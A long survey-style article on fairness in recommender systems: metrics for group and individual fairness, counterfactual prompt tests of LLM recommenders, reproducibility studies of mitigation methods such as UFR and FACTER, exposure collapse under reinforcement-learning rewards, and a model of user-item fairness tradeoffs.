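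In *Properties of Group Fairness Metrics for Rankings*, Schumacher, Sikdar and colleagues (2022) checked 11 metrics against 13 desirable properties. In their simulations, the highest and lowest scores of every exposure metric changed with list length and group proportions, so an employer can't use these scores to compare two recruitment rounds with different shares of female applicants. Most metrics had the properties that matter when a system picks a few items from a large catalogue, but they rarely had those that matter when it ranks everyone, as with the applicants for one job.

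According to the *Overview of the TREC 2022 Fair Ranking Track* (2023), the organisers officially used AWRF to score single rankings despite these limits. Their target was the average of the groups' shares among the relevant documents and their shares worldwide. They ignored documents whose group was completely unknown and multiplied the AWRF score by NDCG to reward systems that were both fair and accurate. As with an average, a high score on one measure can mask a low score on the other.

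Schumacher and colleagues also found that EUR stays the same when two members of one group swap places, even if the less relevant one moves up. Metrics for groups of users can also miss differences between members of the same group.

### Inequality inside groups of users

The usual test of user fairness compares the average NDCG of groups, so it can miss users within a group who get poor recommendations. If four women have NDCG scores of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1, and four men all have 0.5, both averages are 0.5. The gap between the groups is then zero, and so is the Gini index of the two averages. But the Gini index is 0.3 across the eight individuals and 0.4 among the women alone.

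Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues (2025), in *Stairway to Fairness*, measured the size of this effect on real data. They computed all nine existing metrics that can compare two or more user groups, along with the Atkinson index, another measure of income inequality. For individuals, they used the standard deviation, the Gini index and the Atkinson index. Four small language models recommended films, job titles and music artists, once with the user's sensitive attributes in the prompt and once without, which gave eight sets of recommendations per dataset. Each group was defined by a combination of three attributes, which for film viewers were gender, age and occupation. The table gives the results for one model, GLM-4-9B, without sensitive attributes in the prompt.

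| | Films | Jobs | Music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users tested | 620 | 523 | 16,611 |
| Groups | 12 | 36 | 29 |
| Gini index between groups | 0.130 | 0.828 | 0.162 |
| Gini index between individuals | 0.705 | 0.956 | 0.462 |
| Users with at least one successful recommendation | 38% | 5% | 66% |

For films and music, the model looks fairly equal between groups and much less equal between individuals. As the researchers formed groups from more attributes, inequality between groups generally rose, while inequality within groups stayed nearly constant and close to the level of inequality between individuals. They found similar results with two collaborative-filtering recommenders.

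No metric for fairness to individuals consistently ranked the eight sets of recommendations in the same order as any metric for fairness to groups. However, on all three datasets, the Gini and Atkinson indices each scored the same set as fairest to both groups and individuals. A company that does not know its users' gender or age could therefore use either index to make a reasonable guess at which system is fairest to groups.

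The last row of the table helps in interpreting the individual scores. If a share z of users score zero, the Gini index is z when all the others score the same and higher when their scores differ. Since 62 percent of the film viewers had no successful recommendation, their Gini index could not be below 0.62. Some of those failures may reflect gaps in the log rather than poor service. The job data is weaker still, because about 95 percent of users had no successful recommendation and half the groups had seven members or fewer. Neither the individual score nor the group score is therefore informative about fairness between job seekers.

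### Accounting for similarity between users

Unequal recommendation quality is not always unfair, because a listener with very unusual tastes is harder to serve, and individual fairness requires similar treatment only for similar users. Rampisela, Maistro and colleagues pointed out in *Measuring Individual User Fairness with User Similarity and Effectiveness Disparity* (February 2026) that existing metrics accounted for either gaps in quality or similarity between users, but never both.

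Their own metric, Pairwise User Unfairness (PUF), averages sim(u, v) × |S(u) − S(v)| over pairs of users. Here S(u) is the quality of user u's recommendations, measured by a metric such as NDCG, and sim(u, v) is the similarity of the two users, from 0 to 1, based on the overlap between their past choices. A PUF of 0 is the fairest.

Suppose Mara and Ines have a similarity of 0.9, and each has a similarity of 0.1 to Tom. If Mara and Ines each have an NDCG of 0.9 and Tom has 0.1, PUF is (0 + 0.08 + 0.08)/3, or about 0.05. If Ines and Tom swap scores, PUF is (0.72 + 0 + 0.08)/3, or about 0.27. The Gini index and the standard deviation are the same in both cases because they depend only on the three scores, not on who has them.

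The researchers compared PUF with the existing metrics on four datasets and seven recommenders. In an artificial test, they first gave every user relevant items, then gave useless lists to another tenth of the users at each step. PUF and the standard deviation peaked when half the users had useless lists and fell as more users received them, while the Gini index kept rising. An older metric, which compares the items that similar users receive but not the quality of those items, hardly changed.

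Rampisela and colleagues consider it a defect that the Gini index rises when quality falls. Whether it is one depends on the kind of inequality being measured. When nine in ten users get nothing useful, the average difference between pairs of users is small, but the remaining tenth gets all the benefit. The standard deviation measures absolute differences, while the Gini index measures differences relative to the average benefit.

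PUF also has weaknesses. Its scores on a dataset of short videos were all between 0.0000 and 0.0003, although the same paper criticises another metric for never exceeding 0.0052. The recommender with the best PUF score on that dataset was the fairest largely because it gave almost all users poor recommendations. Its NDCG was by far the lowest, at 0.009 against 0.038 for the most accurate recommender.

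The similarity weights also reflect a judgement that people may dispute. A listener with 10 recorded plays can't have much overlap with one who has 1,000, so PUF gives little weight to a gap between them. A service could therefore neglect its less active listeners with little effect on its score.

### Changing one detail in a prompt

Recommenders built on large language models can take a description of the user in ordinary words, so researchers can test directly whether a sensitive attribute affects the recommendations. They write two prompts with the same history of likes, change only the stated gender or nationality, and compare the recommended lists. Ma and colleagues describe FaiRLLM, a 2023 benchmark, and several successors that work this way.

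Jaccard similarity, a common measure of the difference, is the number of items in both lists divided by the number in at least one. Two ten-item lists that share six items have a similarity of 6/14, or 0.43.

Ma and colleagues caution that a different list may reflect a legitimate difference in preferences rather than unfairness. For example, stating a nationality may change a list greatly by bringing in songs in the user's own language, without harming anyone. But a user may lose a good deal even when the lists are nearly identical, if stating a gender replaces one well-paid vacancy with a worse one. Later tests, such as CFaiRLLM, therefore measure whether the change reduces the benefit to the user, which requires an accurate estimate of what each user wants.

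*Fair on the Surface?* (Lu, Fayyazi and colleagues, August 2026) introduced FairGap, a benchmark that also measures changes inside the model. It covers films, books and video games. Each prompt contains up to 20 items from a real user's history and one cue about gender, age or race, such as "The user is a woman" or "The user is a man". Six open-weight models, with roughly 7 to 34 billion parameters, each recommended ten items per prompt.

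FairGap measures how much a model's recommendations and hidden states differ between the two versions of a prompt. Output shift is 1 minus the rank-biased overlap of the two recommendation lists, a similarity measure that gives the top positions the most weight. Identical lists therefore have an output shift of 0. Internal shift is 1 minus the cosine similarity of the model's hidden states, the rows of numbers it computes while processing each prompt. It is averaged over four depths, with more weight on those where a simple classifier can best identify the attribute. The researchers then computed the rank correlation between the two shifts across users. The table gives averages over the six models.

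| Changed attribute | Output shift: films | Books | Games | Correlation with internal shift: films | Books | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 0.453 | 0.684 | 0.676 | 0.115 | 0.065 | 0.120 |
| Age | 0.631 | 0.817 | 0.582 | 0.123 | 0.073 | 0.131 |
| Race | 0.707 | 0.836 | 0.406 | 0.224 | 0.055 | 0.040 |

A single cue changed the lists substantially. Race had the largest effect for films and books but the smallest for games. The share of recommendations that matched a user's usual genres also differed between the two versions, by an average of 0.03 to 0.31 depending on the model, domain and attribute. These are absolute differences, so they do not show which group got the worse list.

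The main results also lack a control, such as a change to an irrelevant sentence, so it is hard to separate a model's response to race or gender from its general sensitivity to wording. Lu and colleagues repeated the test with three styles of prompt and found the same broad pattern, but each style contained the identity cue.

The low correlations mean that changes in the recommendations do not reliably indicate changes in the hidden states. Some users got similar lists from both prompts even though the hidden states differed more than usual. Lu and colleagues call this silent internal bias and argue that a test of outputs cannot detect it. However, they derive the threshold for a large internal shift from the data, so a shift is large only relative to those of other users. For films and books, the average internal shift was only between 0.001 and 0.023. Hidden states would also be expected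 to differ somewhat whenever a model processes "woman" instead of "man". This difference harms users only if it eventually leads to worse recommendations, for instance after a follow-up request, and pairs of single prompts cannot establish whether it does.

In an experiment with two Qwen models, researchers suppressed the pattern associated with gender in the hidden states of the five most gender-sensitive layers. In the larger model, the internal shift on film prompts fell to about an eighth of its original size, but the output shift rose from 0.359 to 0.764. In the smaller model, the output shift rose from 0.400 to 0.499 for films and from 0.381 to 0.588 for books.

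Lu and colleagues conclude that audits need both measures. The internal measure may help engineers understand why a remedy failed. But the lists became more dependent on gender, which an ordinary comparison of outputs would have revealed. The experiment is therefore better evidence against using internal shift as a target than for adding it to every audit. It covers only gender and one family of models, and the researchers leave the leading closed models to future work.

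### Why a longer menu has not made the choice easier

The people who choose among these metrics often work under time pressure and without training in ethics, according to *RecSys Fairness Metrics* (Smith and Beattie, 2022). This position paper draws on earlier studies and on the first interviews of a project to design a decision aid. Smith was at the University of Colorado and Beattie at Spotify.

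A team must first decide whether to measure fairness to users or to providers, and to groups or to individuals. It must also decide which part of the system to test, because a recommender may select candidates in one step and order them in another. It must then set parameters and thresholds for each metric. A new metric adds an option to one of these decisions, but the team must still make the others. Smith and Beattie observe that a team may feel pressure to "just choose one" so that it can begin an audit, without knowing whether it is heading in the right direction.

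The central difficulty with fairness metrics is construct validity, or whether a metric measures what it is supposed to measure. A team has to find a plausible metric, check that it fits the concern, compare it with existing metrics and establish whether it adds anything. The comparisons by Raj and Ekstrand and by the Copenhagen group help with the last two tasks. A team can't use them to decide whether its concern is that too few people hear women's songs or that some listeners get poor recommendations.

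Practitioners also face organisational obstacles. In studies that Smith and Beattie cite, practitioners worried that blind spots would lead them to overlook a vulnerable group, and some said that their employers provided resources for fairness work only when it suited business goals. Teams in a company without shared values may also adopt conflicting metrics. Sometimes a company does not have full control over the choice of metric, as with the one in Meta's legal settlement over housing advertisements.

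Existing guidance is a poor fit for recommenders. One published decision tree asks whether an intervention is "punitive or assistive", which assumes some knowledge of policy terms. The tree is meant for systems that give yes-or-no answers, whereas a recommender produces a ranked list, and there is rarely a correct answer to compare the list with. *Measuring the Immeasurable* (Smith, 2025), a doctoral dissertation, returns to the question of best practice.

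Smith and Beattie suggest using algorithmic impact assessments, in which engineers describe the worst effects a system might have, and then looking for a metric that measures those effects. For Mara's four songs, a team worried that female musicians earn too little might compare exposure with group size. A team worried that the system underrates good songs by women might use pairwise accuracy, but would need relevance data without the same bias.

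## Fifteen mitigation methods, eight of them tested under one protocol

In *Consumer Fairness in Recommender Systems*, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues (2022) searched leading conferences and journals for methods that reduce unfairness to users. They found 15 and tried to run them all under the same conditions.

The team counted eight of the fifteen methods as reproducible, meaning that their code worked and needed only small changes to accept another dataset. Only two of the eight papers linked to complete code, so the team got the rest from the researchers who designed the methods. The other seven methods may be good, but outsiders can't easily test them without usable code.

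The results in the eight original papers gave no basis for ranking the methods. Seven papers used the film dataset MovieLens 1M, but one tested on a tenth of the ratings, two rotated through five test sets and one did not state its split. The papers applied their methods to different recommenders, and only two shared a fairness metric. Often the evidence showed only that the new method was better than no mitigation.

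### How the three types of method work

Suppose Mara's streaming service gives men better recommendations than women. In 2018, Ekstrand and co-authors proposed rebalancing the data before training. If the log holds 700,000 plays by men and 300,000 by women, an engineer draws 300,000 of the men's plays at random, adds all of the women's and trains the usual model on the resulting 600,000 plays. Men and women then contribute equally to the training data, but the model learns from 40 percent less of it.

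Kamishima and co-authors, also in 2018, changed the training itself. Ordinary training minimises the squared differences between actual ratings r and predicted ratings r̂. The simplest version of their method minimises

Σ(r − r̂)² + η(m₁ − m₂)²

where m₁ and m₂ are the average predicted ratings for men and women, and η sets the strength of the penalty. If the averages are 3.8 and 3.4, the penalty is 0.16η. Training can reduce it by bringing the averages together, at the price of larger errors on some ratings. The aim is to make predictions independent of gender, even where men and women really do rate things differently.

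In 2021 Li, Chen and co-authors published user-oriented fairness re-ranking (UFR), a method designed for people who use a service less. UFR searches for the lists with the highest total predicted score, provided that average list quality for two groups differs by no more than a set limit. Suppose Mara is a heavy user, Tom is a light one, and each gets two songs out of three candidates.

| Listener | Candidate 1 | Candidate 2 | Candidate 3 |
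|---|---|---|---|
| Mara | 0.9, relevant | 0.8, relevant | 0.7, not relevant |
| Tom | 0.6, not relevant | 0.5, relevant | 0.4, relevant |

When songs are chosen by predicted score alone, Mara gets two relevant songs and Tom gets one. If the limit on the gap is zero, UFR could give Tom his second and third candidates, which lowers the total score from 2.8 to 2.6. Giving Mara her first and third instead lowers the total only to 2.7, so UFR chooses that option. The two lists are now equally good, but only because Mara's got worse. The constraint limits the size of the gap and does not specify whose list should change.

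### Results on films and music

Boratto and colleagues used two datasets: MovieLens 1M, with about a million ratings from 6,040 users, 28 percent of them women, and Last.fm 1K, with the listening histories of 268 users, 42 percent of them women. They kept each user's latest 20 percent of interactions for testing, or a random 20 percent where the data had no dates. They tuned every model, with and without mitigation, by trying every combination from a list of settings (grid search). They tested each mitigation method on the recommenders its designers had used.

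The team measured fairness in two ways. The accuracy gap is the average NDCG of the larger group minus that of the smaller one. The score distance, known as the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, is the largest difference between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predicted scores. It is 0 when the distributions are identical. The table shows results by gender, before and after mitigation, for four methods that work on ranked lists. A positive gap means men got better lists. Balanced neighbourhoods is a training method that draws each user's recommendations from equal numbers of male and female peers. Fair co-clustering sorts users and items into blocks while taking gender into account.

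| Method (recommender) | Films: NDCG | Films: gap | Films: score distance | Music: NDCG | Music: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebalancing (ItemKNN) | 0.140 → 0.134 | 0.038 → 0.030 | 0.030 → 0.031 | 0.287 → 0.286 | −0.127 → −0.116 |
| UFR (PMF) | 0.123 → 0.123 | 0.020 → 0.015 | 0.026 → 0.006 | 0.163 → 0.164 | −0.069 → −0.049 |
| Balanced neighbourhoods (SLIM-U) | 0.084 → 0.084 | 0.022 → 0.028 | 0.032 → 0.115 | 0.348 → 0.301 | −0.128 → 0.072 |
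| Fair co-clustering (LBM) | 0.044 → 0.021 | 0.006 → 0.004 | 0.013 → 0.025 | 0.144 → 0.212 | −0.035 → −0.058 |

Most methods reduced accuracy only slightly, but most also did little to improve fairness. The balanced neighbourhoods method widened the gap on the film data, and on the music data it turned an advantage for women into one for men.

The gap can also shrink without anyone getting better recommendations. If the overall NDCG is an average over all users, the figures for rebalancing on films imply that the gap narrowed only because men's NDCG fell from 0.151 to 0.142, while women's stayed at about 0.113.

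The two fairness measures often gave conflicting results. A recommender that showed everybody the most popular films had a score distance of only 0.007, because its scores hardly depend on who the user is. Its accuracy gap was 0.035, one of the largest, presumably because the popular films suited men better. On film ratings, one of the fuller versions of the method by Kamishima and co-authors cut the score distance between men and women from 0.056 to 0.032, but increased the gap in prediction error from 0.029 to 0.046, to women's disadvantage. Its designers had aimed at independence, so the score distance is the fair test of their method, while the error gap shows what a service might give up by using it.

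Some methods may appear successful only because they were applied to a weak model. One method adds invented users to the training data, with ratings chosen to make the model fairer to real users. Applied to a recommender called ALS on the music data, it cut the typical prediction error from 1.490 to 1.189 rating points and the gender gap in error from 0.145 to 0.029. Another method in the study used a version of ALS built from different code, which had an error of 1.145 and a gap of 0.016 before any treatment, so switching to that version would have reduced both more than the fairness method did.

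No group got worse results in every test. On the film dataset, every recommender without mitigation produced worse lists for women than for men, and nine out of ten produced significantly worse lists for users aged 35 and over. On the music dataset, women got better lists than men, and the difference was significant in seven cases out of ten. When the task was to predict ratings instead of ranking items, older users got more accurate predictions on both datasets. Being a woman or belonging to the smaller group is therefore a poor guide to who needs protection on a particular service.

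Boratto and colleagues still could not say which method was best. Many methods could not easily be run on another method's recommender, so rebalancing on ItemKNN and UFR on PMF remain different experiments even with the same data and metrics. The significance tests compared the two user groups, not results before and after mitigation, so some of the smaller improvements could be due to chance.

### The same re-ranker on other data and groups

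Rahmani, Naghiaei and colleagues (2022), in *Experiments on Generalizability of User-Oriented Fairness in Recommender Systems*, concentrated on UFR, testing it on eight datasets and six recommenders with two ways of dividing users. The first compared the most active 5 percent of users with everyone else, as UFR's designers had done. The second compared the 20 percent of users whose histories contained the most popular items with everyone else.

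UFR's designers had assumed that the re-ranker has access to relevance labels, which a live service doesn't have for new recommendations. Rahmani and colleagues instead estimated relevance from the training data.

Across all their experiments, the gap between groups shrank by 42 percent on average and overall NDCG rose by about 4 percent. Overall accuracy could rise because the disadvantaged group was much larger. On Epinions, a dataset of consumer reviews, UFR raised one neural recommender's NDCG from 0.043 to 0.049 for less active users and cut it from 0.087 to 0.055 for the active minority. Most of the reduction in the gap again came from the active users' loss, although this time the less active users did gain.

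How much UFR reduced the gap for each recommender depended on how users were grouped. With groups based on activity, UFR reduced the gap less for the neural recommender VAECF than for any of the other five. With groups based on popular items, it reduced the gap most for VAECF. On Epinions, it cut the gap for a recommender of popular items by 72 percent with the activity groups and by 11 percent with the groups based on popular items. UFR also worked better on datasets with more interactions per user.

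These percentages can make small effects look large. On Last.fm, a drop in the gap from 0.0024 to 0.0009 counts as a 62.5 percent improvement, although few listeners would notice a difference of that size.

In 2023 the Cagliari team behind the original comparison, Boratto, Fenu and colleagues, summarised an extended version in *Consumer Fairness Benchmark in Recommendation* and reported a very different result for UFR. In 2022 UFR had reduced one recommender's gender gap on the film data from 0.016 to 0.013 and left its NDCG at 0.112. In the later benchmark, with the same recommender and dataset, the gap fell from 0.017 to 0.001, but NDCG fell from 0.112 to 0.051. By the same calculation as before, women's NDCG halved from about 0.100 to 0.050. The set-up must have changed, perhaps in how strictly UFR enforced the limit on the gap. The scores of some untreated models had also changed, with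 one falling from 0.068 to 0.022.

Boratto and colleagues also proposed eight properties of a good method. It should run on many recommenders and work on them, reduce unfairness without reversing it, succeed across datasets and groups, and cope with unbalanced data. It should also run from published code, handle large datasets and preserve accuracy. They graded each method only as above or below the others. UFR was the only one to reduce unfairness consistently, and rebalancing preserved accuracy best, but neither worked well when moved to other recommenders. Readers who already know which property matters most can use these grades to choose a method, but the grades don't provide a general ranking.

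### Combined biases and bundles of products

Two later studies concern fairness to items. Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, examined how two biases in rating data combine. Popular items get more ratings, and higher ones. To test whether the high ratings add to the unfairness, the team changed popular items' top ratings to the lowest possible rating. Exposure became more equal, even though each item had as many ratings as before.

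Their practical remedy, which is gentler, replaces each rating with its percentile among all the ratings of the same item. The percentile is 100p/(n + 1), where n is the item's number of ratings and p is the last position at which the rating occurs when they are sorted from lowest to highest. If a hit song has three ratings of 4 and six of 5, a 4 becomes 30 and a 5 becomes 90. If a little-known song has ratings of 3, 4, 4 and 5, a 4 becomes 60. A 4 counts for less on the hit because most of the hit's ratings are higher.

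Mansoury and colleagues tested this on six recommenders and four datasets, and exposure became more equal in almost every case. Accuracy often held steady or improved. They call the losses in the other cases negligible, though NDCG fell by 7.6 percent in one case on MovieLens, while the share of films that anyone saw rose by 48 percent. The comparison included no other method for adjusting the data, so it doesn't show that percentiles are the best choice.

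The team also fed the new ratings into existing re-rankers and varied how many candidates the re-rankers could choose from. With ordinary ratings and 100 candidates per user, a re-ranker called FairMatch showed 25 percent of the films to at least one user, with an NDCG of 0.068. With percentiles and 20 candidates, it showed 34 percent, with an NDCG of 0.11. Even in this better result, exposure was very unequal, with a Gini index of about 0.95. Longer candidate lists generally gave more equal exposure, lower accuracy and longer running times, so a comparison of two re-rankers is of little use if one had more candidates.

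In *A Reproducibility Study of Product-side Fairness in Bundle Recommendation*, Nguyen, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared four recommenders that suggest sets of items, such as playlists or outfits. None had a fairness treatment. The team tested them on three datasets with six metrics of exposure for popular and unpopular items. On the playlist data, CrossCBR was the fairest of the four by all six metrics when the team measured exposure for whole playlists. When they measured exposure for the songs inside, it was the least fair by four metrics and the fairest by one. A service could therefore give little-known playlists a fair chance while well-known songs still got most of the attention.

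On outfits, CrossCBR was the fairest to individual garments by exposed utility ratio, which compares exposure with relevance. But it was the least fair by expected exposure disparity, which is lowest when popular and unpopular garments get the same total exposure. Fixing the data and the split therefore does not help if researchers can still choose the metric after seeing the results.

### FACTER and its moving threshold

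Recommenders built on large language models have led to new mitigation methods, and older methods do not always work on them. In *Preprocessing Choices in Fine-Tuning Data Matter* (2026), rebalancing the training data by gender lowered the hit rate (the share of users whose next choice is among the top ten recommendations) from 12.47 to 11.32 percent and widened the gap between men and women from 0.45 to 1.21 percentage points. Rebalancing by age, however, narrowed the gap between age groups.

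*FACTER* (Fayyazi, Kamal and Pedram, 2025) proposed a method that changes only the model's instructions, so a company can apply it to a model it cannot retrain. The paper reported up to 95.5 percent fewer fairness violations while accuracy stayed high. In *Reproducing FACTER* (2026), López-Feliu, van Loo and colleagues at the University of Amsterdam rebuilt the method from scratch with help from its designers.

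1. The model recommends films to users whose later choices are on record. Each recommendation gets a score S = d + 0.7Δ. Here d is its distance in meaning from what the user chose. Δ is its largest distance from the recommendations for people with similar histories but a different gender, age or occupation.
2. FACTER sets a threshold Q that 90 percent of these scores do not exceed.
3. New users arrive one at a time. A recommendation with a score above Q counts as a violation.
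4. If the same pairing of group and genre, such as women and romance films, turns up at least three times among the 50 latest violations, FACTER adds an instruction to avoid that pairing.
5. After each violation, the threshold changes to 0.95Q + 0.05S.

Because S is higher than Q in every violation, the last step always raises the threshold. If Q is 1.2 and a violation scores 1.6, Q rises to 1.22. The number of violations can therefore fall even if the recommendations stay the same.

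To separate these effects, López-Feliu and colleagues also counted violations against the original threshold. For comparison, they added a simple method, a fixed instruction to be fair. The table shows their results on film data for one model, Llama 3 8B. In the first task the model named films freely, and in the second it ranked 40 candidates that included the right answers.

| | No fairness instruction | Fixed instruction | FACTER |
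|---|---|---|---|
| Free naming: NDCG | 0.035 | 0.030 | 0.029 |
| Free naming: violations, original threshold | 42.7 | 41.0 | 35.3 |
| Free naming: violations, moving threshold | – | – | 9.0 |
| Ranking: NDCG | 0.466 | 0.456 | 0.438 |
| Ranking: violations, original threshold | 61.3 | 55.7 | 60.3 |
| Ranking: violations, moving threshold | – | – | 7.7 |

Most of the apparent improvement disappears when the threshold stays constant. In the ranking task, the fixed instruction did about as well as FACTER with a fraction of the computation. In both tasks, changing a user's stated gender, age and occupation altered the recommendations slightly more under FACTER than with no fairness instruction.

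The accuracy results are harder to interpret. Fayyazi and co-authors reported an NDCG of 0.445 for FACTER on films, but the replication found 0.029. The original paper did not specify which films counted as correct answers, and López-Feliu and colleagues used each user's next ten reviews. A more generous definition would raise the score, so the low figure doesn't refute the original result. The score of 0.438 in the ranking task doesn't confirm it either, because picking films from a short list is much easier.

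The second dataset, of Amazon film reviews, has no information on gender, age or occupation. The researchers assigned these attributes artificially, as earlier work had done, so the results measure how stable the model is and are not evidence about real women and men. They also could not run UP5, the main method competing with FACTER, because files were missing from its public code. *FAIDER* (2026) compares a newer method with both UP5 and FACTER on film and Amazon data. It also includes a model with no fairness control, but not the fixed instruction that proved so hard to beat.

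### Exposure collapse in reinforcement learning

Training can also create a bias that a mitigation method then has to remove. Some developers improve language-model recommenders with reinforcement learning. The model generates recommendations, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A convenient reward is the score that an ordinary collaborative-filtering model gives each item for each user.

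Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What Gets Hacked in a Collaborative Reward for LLM Recommenders*, found that a collaborative reward can cause exposure collapse, which they define as a drop of at least 30 percent in the number of different items that rank first for at least one user. In their test on 15,750 users of Amazon's beauty section, that number fell from 1,317 before reinforcement learning to 837 afterwards. The hit rate barely changed, from 8.51 to 8.43 percent, so measuring accuracy alone would not have revealed the collapse. For sports products, the number of different items ranking first fell from 840 to 169. Users whose next purchase was moderately popular suffered much of the harm, with their hit rate falling by 9 to 56 percent across the four settings that the team tried.

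The model that supplied the scores did not cause the problem by itself, since 3,407 beauty products came first for at least one user when it ranked them directly. The researchers therefore split each score into the item's average across users and the current user's deviation from that average. Suppose a hit has an average of 5 and Mara's score for it is 5.5, while a folk song has an average of 2 and her score is 4. The hit has the higher score, but the folk song has the larger deviation, 2 compared with 0.5. A random reward left the number of beauty products that ranked first for at least one user almost unchanged, at 1,313. Using only the average as the reward reduced the number to 32, while using only the deviation raised it to 1,830.

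These results suggest correcting the reward by subtracting each item's average. A stronger correction also divides by the item's standard deviation, so that items whose scores vary a lot between users do not dominate. On sports products, the number of different items ranked first rose from 169 to 699 with the first correction and to 1,652 with the second. The best competing method, a penalty for popular items, reached 349. Both corrections also improved the hit rate on sports products, but on beauty products they lowered it from 8.43 to about 8.15 percent.

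Within each setting, every version started from the same model, trained for the same number of steps and ran three times, so the comparison is much better controlled than most. However, the models were small and the tests were offline. Li and colleagues caution that broader exposure does not show that a system is fair to users or providers.

### How the set-up changes the ranking

Researchers usually drop users and items with little data. *Mitigating Popularity Bias in Recommendation with Global Listwise Learning and Progressive Bi-Weighting* (2026) runs all the methods on the same basic recommender, which is good practice, but keeps only users and items with at least 20 interactions. *Dataset Pruning in RecSys and ML* (2025), a thesis, reports that this common filter leaves at most 15 percent of users in 80 percent of the datasets it covers. Accuracy can then look better than it would in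 real use, particularly when researchers filter the test data too. The filter also removes many of the light users for whom methods like UFR were designed.

The split between training and test data also matters. Boratto and colleagues tested on each user's latest choices where they could, while Mansoury and colleagues chose test ratings at random. With a random split, a model can use what Mara played in December to predict what she played in October, which no live service can do. With either kind of split, a method can lose accuracy just because it promotes songs that the old system rarely showed.

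The measured benefit of a method can depend on tuning. In one experiment by Li and colleagues, 776 different beauty products appeared in first place with the raw reward and 841 with the first correction. Those figures are for a low learning rate, the setting that determines how far each training step changes the model. At a rate about 30 times as high, the numbers were 482 and 873, so the difference grew from 65 to 391. Somebody who tuned only one of the two versions could make the correction look almost useless or highly effective.

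The choice of groups is just as important. Boratto and colleagues had to divide users into two age groups because many of the methods could handle only two. To make the groups similar in size, they set the boundary at 35 for films and 25 for music. A 30-year-old therefore counts as a younger user in the film test and an older user in the music test, so the results for "older users" cover different age ranges.

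Newer papers still adjust the test to the method. *Aligning Performance with Contribution* (2026) uses different evaluation settings for each competing method. For instance, one competing method produces lists of varying length, so the comparison with it uses its average list length. This makes each comparison fairer, but the competing methods' scores cannot be compared with one another.

### What a sound comparison would fix and report

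| Part of the test | Keep the same for every method | Publish with the results |
|---|---|---|
| Data | Dataset version and filters | Users and items left after each filter |
| Split | Test users and test choices | How the split works, and the size of each group in the test set |
| Recommender | Several base models, with equally long candidate lists | Accuracy and fairness before treatment |
| Tuning | Number of settings tried, and the rule for choosing among them | All settings tried, and the ones chosen |
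| Fairness | Groups, metrics and thresholds, chosen in advance | Scores for each group as well as the gap, and results for a second way of grouping |
| Rivals | A well-tuned untreated model and a cheap simple remedy | Code and computing cost |
| Chance | Number of repeated runs | Spread between runs, and a test of the change from before to after |

Most methods also have a setting that trades accuracy for fairness, such as η or the limit on the gap in UFR. A single result per method therefore mostly reflects the setting its designers chose. A better test would run each method at several settings and compare fairness at the same level of accuracy. Some methods can't run on every recommender, and a comparison should report that as a result instead of leaving those methods out. A full test would also retrain the recommender several times to see whether an improvement lasts.

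Later work has only partly closed the gap in comparisons. Researchers now know a good deal about how UFR behaves on different data and which part of a reward narrows a language model's recommendations. But none of these studies tests rebalancing, a fairness term and re-ranking on the same well-tuned recommenders with equal effort, so a company choosing between the three types still has to run that test on its own data.

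## A mathematical model of what fairness to items costs users

Benchmarks of mitigation methods show how much accuracy each method lost, but not whether a better method could have avoided the loss. In *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024) used a mathematical model to work out how well the best possible system could serve its users while guaranteeing every item a minimum benefit.

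### The optimisation problem

In the model, each user gets one recommendation, which the system may draw at random from several items.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| m, n | Number of users and number of items |
| wᵢⱼ | Value of recommending item j to user i, such as the chance of a purchase; user and item benefit equally |
| ρᵢⱼ | Probability that the system recommends item j to user i; each user's probabilities add up to 1 |
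| Uᵢ | User i's expected value, Σⱼ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ, divided by the value of that user's favourite item |
| Iⱼ | Item j's expected value, Σᵢ ρᵢⱼwᵢⱼ, divided by what it would get if every user saw it |
| Uₘᵢₙ, Iₘᵢₙ | The lowest Uᵢ of any user and the lowest Iⱼ of any item |
| I*ₘᵢₙ | The highest Iₘᵢₙ that any choice of probabilities can reach |
| γ | Strength of the guarantee to items, from 0 (none) to 1 (full) |

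The system chooses the probabilities ρ that

maximise Uₘᵢₙ, subject to Iₘᵢₙ ≥ γ × I*ₘᵢₙ.

It therefore maximizes the outcome for the worst-off user while giving the worst-off item at least a share γ of its best attainable outcome. Without the division in Iⱼ, an item that nobody likes much would have to be recommended to nearly everyone to match the others.

With no guarantee, every user gets their favourite item and Uₘᵢₙ is 1. The price of fairness is the proportion by which Uₘᵢₙ falls when γ rises from 0 to 1.

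Suppose Mara and Tom each get one of two songs, and both value the folk song at 1 and the chart hit at 0.2. Each song's Iⱼ is then its share of the recommendations, and the two shares add up to 1, so the minimum can be at most one half. Under a full guarantee, each listener gets each song half the time, and their expected value falls from 1 to 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, a price of fairness of 40 percent. Always giving Mara the folk song and Tom the hit would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would leave Tom with 0.2.

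If Tom has the opposite tastes, equal exposure makes neither listener worse off, because both can have their favourite song. Each song then gets a value of 1 out of a possible 1.2, and no other allocation gives the worse-off song a higher value.

### Why diverse tastes lower the price

Greenwood and colleagues generalise this example to any number of items and two types of user who value the items in exactly opposite orders. They prove that the price of fairness is lowest when the two types are equally common and rises as either becomes more common.

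A guarantee ties all the users' recommendations together, so the system can't choose each user's recommendations separately. The proof simplifies the problem in three steps. First, under a full guarantee every item must have the same Iⱼ, because otherwise the system could move some probability from an item with a higher Iⱼ to the items with the lowest. Second, users with identical tastes can have identical probabilities, since averaging their probabilities changes no item's total and can't hurt the worst-off user. Third, with K types of user, there is a best solution in which at most K − 1 items go to more than one type. With two types, at most one item is shared, which leaves a single solution that Greenwood and colleagues can write as a formula.

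For the two songs, with the same values of 1 and 0.2, the formula gives these results under a full guarantee:

| Listeners who prefer folk | Chance that a folk fan gets the hit | Folk fan's expected value | Price of fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0% | 1.00 | 0% |
| 75% | 24% | 0.81 | 19% |
| 90% | 38% | 0.69 | 31% |
| All | 50% | 0.60 | 40% |

Wherever there are hit fans, they always get the hit, so the majority pays the whole price.

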